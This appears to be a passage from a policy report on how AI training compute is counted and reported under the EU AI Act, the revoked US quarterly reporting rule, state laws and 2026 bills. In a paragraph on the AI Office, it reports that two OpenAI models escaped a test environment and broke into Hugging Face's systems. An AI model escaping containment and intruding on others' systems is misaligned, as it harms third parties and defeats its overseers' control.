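Meta also used over 25 million synthetic examples. Generating text requires only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the 405B model generated them all, at 1,000 tokens each, that took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.05% of the main run. Meta often generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best. With 30 attempts for every example kept, the share rises to 1.6%. The share was much larger for Microsoft's phi-4. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data took compute equal to about 25% of its pre-training compute, and notes that a different model,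 GPT-4o, generated the data.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and producing those attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. A formula that counted only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the practice games because the games' value for training depends on the program's current state. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon exceed pre-training compute.

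In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a developer used Llama 405B to teach a model with 8 billion parameters, over 15 trillion tokens. Training the student would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the teacher over the same tokens would take another 1.2 × 10²⁵, and training the teacher had already taken 3.8 × 10²⁵. The developer could therefore report a total of 0.07, 1.3 or 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on how many of these steps it counts. Erben and colleagues would choose the middle figure, which is above the EU threshold. Epoch AI finds that current policies typically count only the student's training.

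### Proposed accounting rules

Erben and colleagues start from the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which they describe as a consensus among several leading developers. They extend it because the AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, which the guidance doesn't fully address. They would also let companies leave operations out of detailed tracking if those operations add up to less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. For a run the size of Llama's, 20% is 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three-quarters of the EU threshold.

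Erben and colleagues would decide whether a model exceeds the threshold by using the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but for Llama both give 4.1 × 10²⁵. Averaging reduces honest error but also makes cheating easier. A developer with a true hardware total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ could report a false model-based total of 0.7 × 10²⁵. The two would differ by less than a factor of two, and their mean would be 0.95 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. Using the higher estimate would prevent this, but it would also put some honest developers over the threshold when their true total is slightly below it.

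Erben and colleagues' rule for combined models has a similar weakness. If a developer builds one model out of several existing ones, the rule by default counts only the one that took the most compute. They acknowledge that a company could hide compute by combining a large model with many slightly smaller ones, but have seen no evidence that this is common.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) also treats gaming as a central concern. It proposes seven principles for accounting standards that companies in different countries can apply consistently and that do not discourage developers from reducing risks. One way to avoid discouraging them would be to exempt training that makes a model safer, but Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, because the same training can improve both safety and capability.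 A developer could use the exemption to label ordinary training as safety work, so it would need a narrow definition that an auditor could test.

Very low-precision arithmetic is a harder case. For BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall to as little as 0.16. They base this on the energy saved per operation, not on a reduction in the number of operations, yet in their annex they recommend counting all operations equally, whatever their precision. For a model with Llama's parameters and data, the lower multiplier would give 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting all operations equally would give 3.8 × 10²⁵.

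Other researchers want to extend the boundary beyond a model's release. Meta argues that because it shares its models openly, others won't have to use the same energy training them again. But *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) points out that a model such as Llama can lead to hundreds of documented derivatives within months, each requiring more compute and energy. Adding the derivatives' compute to Llama's total would make that total a worse guide to what Llama itself can do. National energy statistics would understate consumption if they left the derivatives out, and the derivatives' developers are better placed than Meta to report it.

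## The EU AI Act: notifying the Commission of large training runs

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell the European Commission when they train, or are about to train, a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Each company estimates the figure itself. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until a year later. The Commission does not appear to have published the result of any check on a compute figure.

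### Two duties: notification and documentation

Under Article 51 of the Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. It then classes the model as having systemic risk, meaning the model could cause harm across the EU market, for example to public health or safety. The provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

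Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

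Article 53 imposes a second duty, which covers many more models and requires more detail. But providers share this information only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, requests it.

| | Notification | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose models, as a rule those above 10²³ FLOP that generate text, speech, images or video |
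| Compute and energy content | Estimated training compute and how the provider estimated it | Training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy use |
| Timing | Within two weeks of knowing | Kept up to date for as long as the model is developed or used |
| Who receives it | The Commission, in every case | The AI Office, on request |

National authorities can ask the AI Office to request the documentation for them. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep it unless the model poses systemic risk.

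The energy figure cannot always serve as a check on the compute figure. Annex XI, which lists what the documentation must contain, allows an estimate. A provider that does not know a model's energy use can work it out from the compute, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Any error in the compute figure then carries over to the energy figure. The rules may become stricter, since the Commission has consulted companies on how to measure AI's energy use and on a possible energy label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

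Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They can leave out compute used for safety tests, for research runs that only informed staff, and for training reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out compute used to train a "teacher" model for distillation, such as the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into Llama in the earlier example.

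### When a developer knows the size of a run

Erben and colleagues divide a model's development into six points, at each of which the developer knows more about the final total:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough design and number of parameters, most compute available | Very high uncertainty |
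| 2. Design of the model | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results of small test runs, settings for the main run | Methods may still change |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final design, chips set aside | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
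| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Late for prevention |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final total | Too late for prevention |

These timings are approximate, and Erben and colleagues inferred much of the sequence from the fact that companies plan carefully before spending large sums.

An early notice gives the regulator more time, but the compute figure in it may be badly wrong. At the first point, the developer has only a rough design and an upper limit on its chips, and it could still abandon the run. By the sixth point, the figure is as accurate as it will get, but the regulator can no longer influence the training.

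Erben and colleagues choose the fourth point. By then the developer has finished its test runs and can estimate total compute with high confidence, but has not yet used most of it. They also think this is the earliest practical point at which a provider can be reasonably certain of crossing the threshold. That certainty starts the two-week notification period under Article 52.

The regulator then has no model to test, and the provider can argue that the model is harmless only by comparing it with existing ones, or with difficulty. This matters less if the regulator mainly wants to evaluate the finished model. Erben and colleagues give the example of an evaluation that takes four weeks to set up. Notifying the regulator on the first day of a two-month run would leave enough time to prepare it.

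The Commission similarly points out that companies allocate compute before the main training run, and tells them to estimate the total before they start it. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the estimate changes.

The two weeks allowed for notification can use up most of the early warning. The study places the fourth point between a few days and two weeks before training, but elsewhere it recommends a first notice when the developer finalises its allocation of compute, typically three to four weeks before. If a developer commits its chips four weeks ahead, the notice arrives at least two weeks before training, but if it commits them three days ahead and takes the full two weeks, the notice arrives on the eleventh day of the run. By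 then, the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would have performed about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run using all of Colossus 2 would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP on its first day.

The notice also contains less than Erben and colleagues recommend. They want it to include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timetable. They also recommend a fuller submission at the end of training and another when the model is final. In its guidelines, the Commission asks in particular for the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of the method. The AI Office often could not carry out a concordance check from that alone and would have to request the underlying figures.

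### The 30% margin

The guidelines require a provider's best judgement to be that its figure is accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". The percentage therefore applies to the number the company reports, not to the true total. If a company reports R, the true total can lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R:

| Reported compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Lowest true total | Highest true total |
|---|---|---|
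| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.95 |

A reported figure of 0.8 × 10²⁵ can correspond to a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A model with any reported figure between about 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ could be on either side of the threshold.

If the Commission had defined the margin as 30% of the true total rather than of the reported figure, a reported 0.8 × 10²⁵ could have meant a true total as high as 1.14 × 10²⁵. A company could also have reported a run of exactly 10²⁵ as 0.70 × 10²⁵ instead of 0.77 × 10²⁵.

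The Commission's guidelines allow a 30% error in compute estimates, but this doesn't change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over it, whatever its provider reported. The provider may never find out, though, because its estimate after training can have the same 30% error as the one before. It could finish the run, calculate 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and send no notification, and still have followed the guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act requires, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

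Honest companies near the threshold also have some choice over which estimate to report. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware method gave a total 16% higher than the count from the model's design. A company with the same gap might calculate 1.05 × 10²⁵ by one method and 0.9 × 10²⁵ by the other. It could report the lower figure, since the higher one is within 30% of it. To show a breach of the guidelines, the Commission would need evidence that the company did not believe its own estimate. The best source of that evidence would be the record of assumptions and uncertainties that providers should keep under the guidelines.

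The margin was partly meant to allow for forecasts that turn out wrong because plans change. A 90-day run forecast to use 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches the threshold if the developer extends it by 23 days at the same rate. The duty to keep monitoring covers this case if the developer complies.

Errors in the compute estimate are unlikely to change whether the largest models must be notified. If the true total for Llama 3.1 405B were 30% lower than the reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would still be 2.7 × 10²⁵, well above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The largest runs have grown several-fold each year since.

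### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B was released in July 2024, so its documentation could fall due three years after release.

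*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and fines work. The European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and this access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

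This access would only partly help the Commission check a compute figure. An evaluator with the weights can count the parameters, one of the two inputs to the 6ND formula, but can't determine from them the other input, the number of training tokens. The regulation doesn't name training logs or the training cluster among the things the Commission can ask to see, although its list is open-ended. The Commission would probably have to request the records under Article 91 and compare them with one another, although false records can also be consistent. Erben and colleagues think it unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand cloud providers' records.

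The timetable for fines suits punishment after the fact. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or five years after it stops if the conduct continues. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

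### Checks since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

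The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. The article describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish the full list, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Neither article suggests that the requests were meant to test compute figures.

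Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published the list or any individual notification. There was also no public sign that it had fined a company for a missing or false notification. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies have notified the Commission, what figures they gave or how accurate those figures were.

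Neither the guidelines nor the implementing regulation sets a schedule of routine audits. The AI Office can check a company whenever it chooses, even without suspicion, as the August requests to more than 30 companies show. Companies that have not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can expect more requests, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. Complaints can also prompt a check, and the AI Office has opened channels to receive them from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Because checks follow no schedule, a developer cannot time a run to avoid them, but it may also go years without being checked.

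Staff numbers limit how often the AI Office can check models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that the regulator could focus on the most advanced models. The threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026.

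An incident in July 2026 showed how much the AI Office depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of this from a company's blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

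The incident also drew attention to a gap in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to the Huxiu article, the escaped models may have been outside the Act's main duties for this reason. In its guidelines, the Commission narrows the gap by treating a model's life as starting with its main training run and expecting notice before that run. It also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells. But a developer that trains a very large model purely for its own research, with no plan to release it, could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

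### Models that never finish training

The notification rule relies on a training run having a beginning. Erben and colleagues object that developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and its training compute builds up gradually. There would then be no single moment when the developer commits its chips to a run above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. Suppose a company has trained a model with 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to add 0.04 × 10²⁵ every month. If the period were twelve months, the company would have to notify at once, because it expects to reach 1.08 × 10²⁵ within that time. If the period were six months, it would not have to notify yet, because it expects to reach 0.84 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues leave the length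 of the period open.

The Commission's guidelines deal with part of the problem by treating all of a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. A company can't restart the compute count by calling each update a new model, and it must notify the Commission once it knows the total will cross the threshold. But a company that plans only a month ahead won't know this until a month before it happens, and by then people may have been using the model for most of a year.

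Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, but not again if the provider goes on to train the same model with ten times as much compute. The new total goes in the technical documentation, which the AI Office has to request. The later submissions that Erben and colleagues propose would help the Office learn of such increases.

A different company that trains an existing model further normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company could therefore add 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on a provider's duties, even though a new model trained with that much compute would be above the threshold.

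### Capability that training compute does not predict

A more basic objection is that the EU's measure, training compute, has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI notes that when the EU drafted the Act, pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a more capable model. Reinforcement learning has weakened that link because it can add a lot of capability with relatively little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

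Models also perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing several answers and choosing the best. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that this separates a model's capability from its training compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, around a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Even if that figure were too low by the full 30% margin, R1 would still be at less than half the threshold. A model working as an agent can be called hundreds of times for one task, and over time the compute used to run a model can far exceed the compute used to train it.

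Epoch AI replies, much as Heim and Koessler do, that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. It expects that the developers that use the most compute will probably continue to produce the most capable models. But it warns that the threshold could fail even at this if the compute that regulators count becomes a small part of what makes models capable. Its examples of other contributors include the training of reward models, which the Commission does not count.

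Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even when it is below the threshold. This answers the objection for a model like R1 but loses the early warning, because someone has to notice how capable the model is, usually after it exists. Lowering the threshold instead would bring in many older and weaker models. Erben and colleagues also accept that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with little additional compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

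They regard compute used to run a model as outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, unless it forms part of the training. Caparelli Piochi would instead have providers declare the most reasoning compute that a user can set for a single call, and test for dangerous capabilities at that level. An auditor could compare the declaration with the service's technical specification and logs, but the provider would produce both, so the figure would still be self-reported. If anyone can download the model, the provider has no logs of how others use it, and Caparelli Piochi would accept a statement in the model card instead.

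## The United States: quarterly compute reports that were proposed and dropped

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that AI developers report their largest training runs every quarter, including runs planned for the following six months. This could have given the government earlier warning than the EU's notification duty does. But four months later, before any company had filed a quarterly report, a new president revoked the executive order the proposal was based on. The state laws that followed use training compute only to decide which developers they cover.

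### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

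The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models, ten times the EU's figure, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The provisional threshold for clusters was a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed or half as many at their 8-bit speed, and the order did not specify which speed applied. Meta's cluster of about 24,000 H100s was too small on either reading, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was also below the threshold for models. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, training runs would have grown from Llama's size to 10²⁶ about seven months after its release, in early 2025.

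The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries that matter to national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, better known for export controls, was responsible for collecting the information. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to.

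### What companies would have reported

The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have made this single survey a regular requirement. Any person or company in the United States, and any foreign branch of a US company, would have had to email the Bureau if they were conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

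The rule also changed the definition of a cluster. The order had counted only machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The Bureau raised the speed threshold to 300 and dropped the single-site condition, so a developer could not have avoided reporting just by spreading its chips over several well-connected buildings.

Notifications were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company had fixed periods in which to answer. The dates below assume that the Bureau replies on the day it receives each answer:

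| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Quarterly | 15 April |
| Answers to the Bureau's questions | 30 days | 15 May |
| Resubmission, if the answers are incomplete | 14 days | 29 May |
| Answers to follow-up questions | 7 days, with extensions on request | 5 June |

The Bureau set no deadlines for itself. If it took two weeks at each of the three later steps, the exchange would finish on 17 July, two days after the next notification was due.

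A developer that planned a run at least six months ahead would first have reported it between three and six months before it began, whereas under the EU's rule a notice can arrive after training has started. But because the reporting dates were fixed, a developer that decided on 16 April to start a 90-day run immediately would not have had to report it until 15 July, when the run was over. Few developers could organise so large a run that quickly, since Erben and colleagues put infrastructure planning at three to twelve months before training. Extending a run already under way would have been easier. A developer might have planned to use 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, decided in late April to continue past the threshold, and reported the change in July.

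The rule was detailed about timing but required little information about compute itself. Developers would have had to notify the Bureau that a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but not to report the total or explain how they had calculated it. The Bureau could have asked for both, because its list of questions was open-ended. The rule also didn't set a margin of error like the EU's 30%.

The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is the convention behind the 6ND formula. Otherwise, a developer could have halved its total by counting each pair as one. The proposal was less clear about whether developers had to add successive stages of training together. "Training" included pre-training and fine-tuning, but the threshold applied to a "training run". A developer that used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning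 could have argued that it had conducted two runs, each too small to report.

### What the Bureau would have checked

The rule's only routine check was whether a company's answers were complete. If they weren't, the company had to resubmit them until they were. The rule included no equivalent procedure for answers that were complete but wrong, no outside auditor and no schedule of inspections.

Under the Defense Production Act, the Bureau could have issued subpoenas, taken sworn testimony, and inspected a company's records and premises. An inspector could have used these powers to compare a reported run with the cluster's logs. But the rule did not commit the Bureau to using them on any particular occasion, so a report could have gone unchecked indefinitely. The Act's maximum penalty for a wilful failure to comply, $10,000 or a year in prison, is also small for companies of this size.

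The cluster reports might have been a more useful check than anything in the correction procedure. A cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second, at 40% utilisation, performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days and about three times as many in a quarter. If its owner had declared no large run, the Bureau would have had good reason to ask what the chips were doing. But the cluster report and the training-run report would have come from different businesses only where the developer rented its cluster. Some reportable runs could also have taken place on clusters too small to report. The 16,384 H100s that trained Llama, for example, would need about six months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

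The Bureau also planned to require a company that had filed one notification to file for each of the next seven quarters, even if only to affirm that it had no reportable activities. A company that didn't report a new training run would then have either missed a filing or signed a false one, and both are easier to prove than a simple omission. This would not have helped find a developer that had never filed, because the duty began only after a first notification.

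How much these gaps mattered depends on what the government wanted the reports for. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, and whether the defence industry could rely on them. It also described the information as vital for ensuring that the models were safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks. The rule did not allow it to stop a run. Quarterly self-reported figures would probably have been good enough for counting developers, but they would have been poor evidence that any particular developer was telling the truth.

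### Burden and confidentiality

Companies had reason to object to the rule, since reporting would take work and might expose their secrets. The Bureau anticipated both objections and asked for comments on how often companies should report and how it should store the data.

The Bureau estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one person's time every quarter. That time would cost very little compared with a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The estimate is uncertain, though, because the Bureau had not yet written the questions and could add topics. A company could reasonably have worried more about having 30 days to answer questions it had never seen than about the hours.

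Confidentiality is the more serious objection. The answers would have covered how each company protected its model weights and whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The Bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive", but replied that the Defense Production Act forbids publishing it unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. This protects companies against disclosure by officials but not against hackers, who would find a single government store of such answers an attractive target. A compute total reveals much less than a description of security measures, so the Bureau could have collected the two separately.

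The same confidentiality would have kept the figures from outside researchers, who could otherwise have compared them with their own estimates.

The Bureau never issued a final rule, so it never formally answered the comments. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and 131 days after the rule was proposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. On 23 January, the White House described the requirements of Executive Order 14110 as unnecessarily burdensome for AI companies.

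The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the Defense Production Act still lets a president demand them. The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, from 2026, expands national security oversight of the most advanced models but, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not require licenses or advance clearance for them. By December 2026 the White House had become more demanding, giving frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

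### California and New York: compute as a definition

The federal government also opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. California, New York and Illinois passed laws anyway. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their main requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and compute reporting is not among them.

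California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the revenue test applies only to this group, so a small company that trains a large enough model still counts as a frontier developer.

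Neither law requires a developer to file its compute total. Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new frontier model publishes a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. They also send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

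Under SB 53, each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations. The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which closes the gap in the federal proposal. The biggest companies have almost certainly passed the threshold, and an exact figure would not change their duties. But a developer that calculates 0.95 × 10²⁶ can conclude that the law does not apply to it, and it does not have to show anyone the calculation. The EU's AI Office could request the documentation for such a model, while California's attorney general would first need a reason to investigate, perhaps a complaint from an employee covered by the law's whistleblower protections.

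Earlier bills went further. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of developers' safety measures and created a state Board of Frontier Models. It would also have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

California's legislature returned to the subject in 2025. A July draft of SB 53 included yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Under the law as passed, large developers only have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. New York's bill also originally included a yearly independent audit, which the final law omits. The auditors would have tested whether developers followed their own safety rules. Dropping the audits did not directly remove a check on compute, but the auditors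 would have been the people most likely to see the training records.

Officials could still ask for more as they implement SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices at this stage to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### The federal bills of 2026

Three federal proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. None had become law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

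Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), again defines frontier models by 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither could have a financial interest in the other apart from the audit fee. Like the audits in the state bills, this one would test compliance with the developer's own safety framework. If the auditor looked at training records too, a yearly visit would fall during a 90-day run only a quarter of the time.

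Under the July text, Commerce would review the compute threshold at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, it would be about 56 times as high after two and a half years. Officials could raise the threshold, which would spare developers of older and weaker models, but they could not lower it to reach a model like DeepSeek-R1, whose developer got strong results from relatively little compute. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

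Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing. Approval before release allows more time for checking than approval before training, but the model already exists by then, and its developer may be using it internally.

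The SAFE AI Act comes closest to continuous inspection. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. The draft would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. With evaluators always on site, a developer could not time a training run to fall between visits. But testing a model does not reveal how much compute went into it, so the evaluators would also need the training logs.

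They might well have to ask for those logs, because the draft would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit the inputs used to develop frontier models. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to slow AI development. If CAISI chose to limit compute, it would need a figure for every covered developer and a way to check it. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If growth continued at the recent rate, the largest runs would by then be about eleven times their present size.

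On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. It would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving labs and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

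Monthly reports would shorten the reporting delay to a few weeks, but the verifier would have to check how developers classified their compute, which is harder than confirming a total. Chip logs can show how many hours a cluster worked, but not whether an experiment that made a model both safer and more capable belongs under risk reduction or research. A developer close to its cap would have a strong incentive to classify it as risk reduction.

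## Data centre energy registers in the EU and the United States

Since 2024, larger data centres in the EU have had to report their energy use every year, regardless of what their computers are used for. In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a similar annual survey. Neither government designed its register for AI oversight, but a training run that reaches the EU's compute threshold can use about as much electricity as a typical European data centre does in a year.

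In the EU's first reporting round, only about a third of the estimated number of data centres submitted figures, and many of those figures were implausible. The first public analysis came out 18 months after the year it covered.

### What European operators report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres whose computing equipment has a nominal power demand of at least 500 kW. By 15 May each year, operators report on the previous calendar year, either through a national scheme or directly to a European database. They report each site's capacity, floor area, water use, reused heat and renewable energy. They also report its total energy use and the energy use of its computing equipment, which are used to calculate its power usage effectiveness (PUE).

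The 500 kW threshold is low enough to cover almost any site that matters for AI. If each H100 and its share of the server and network need about 1 kW, 500 kW could power 500 chips, which would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. But operators do not have to report what they use their computers for.

Operators must keep a record of their measuring points and meters for at least ten years. These records would help a later auditor, but the regulation doesn't provide for one.

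### A first round that took 18 months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January to December 2023 | Data centres use the energy |
| 14 March 2024 | The Commission adopts the regulation defining the figures |
| 15 September 2024 | Reports are due |
| June 2025 | Some reports are still arriving |
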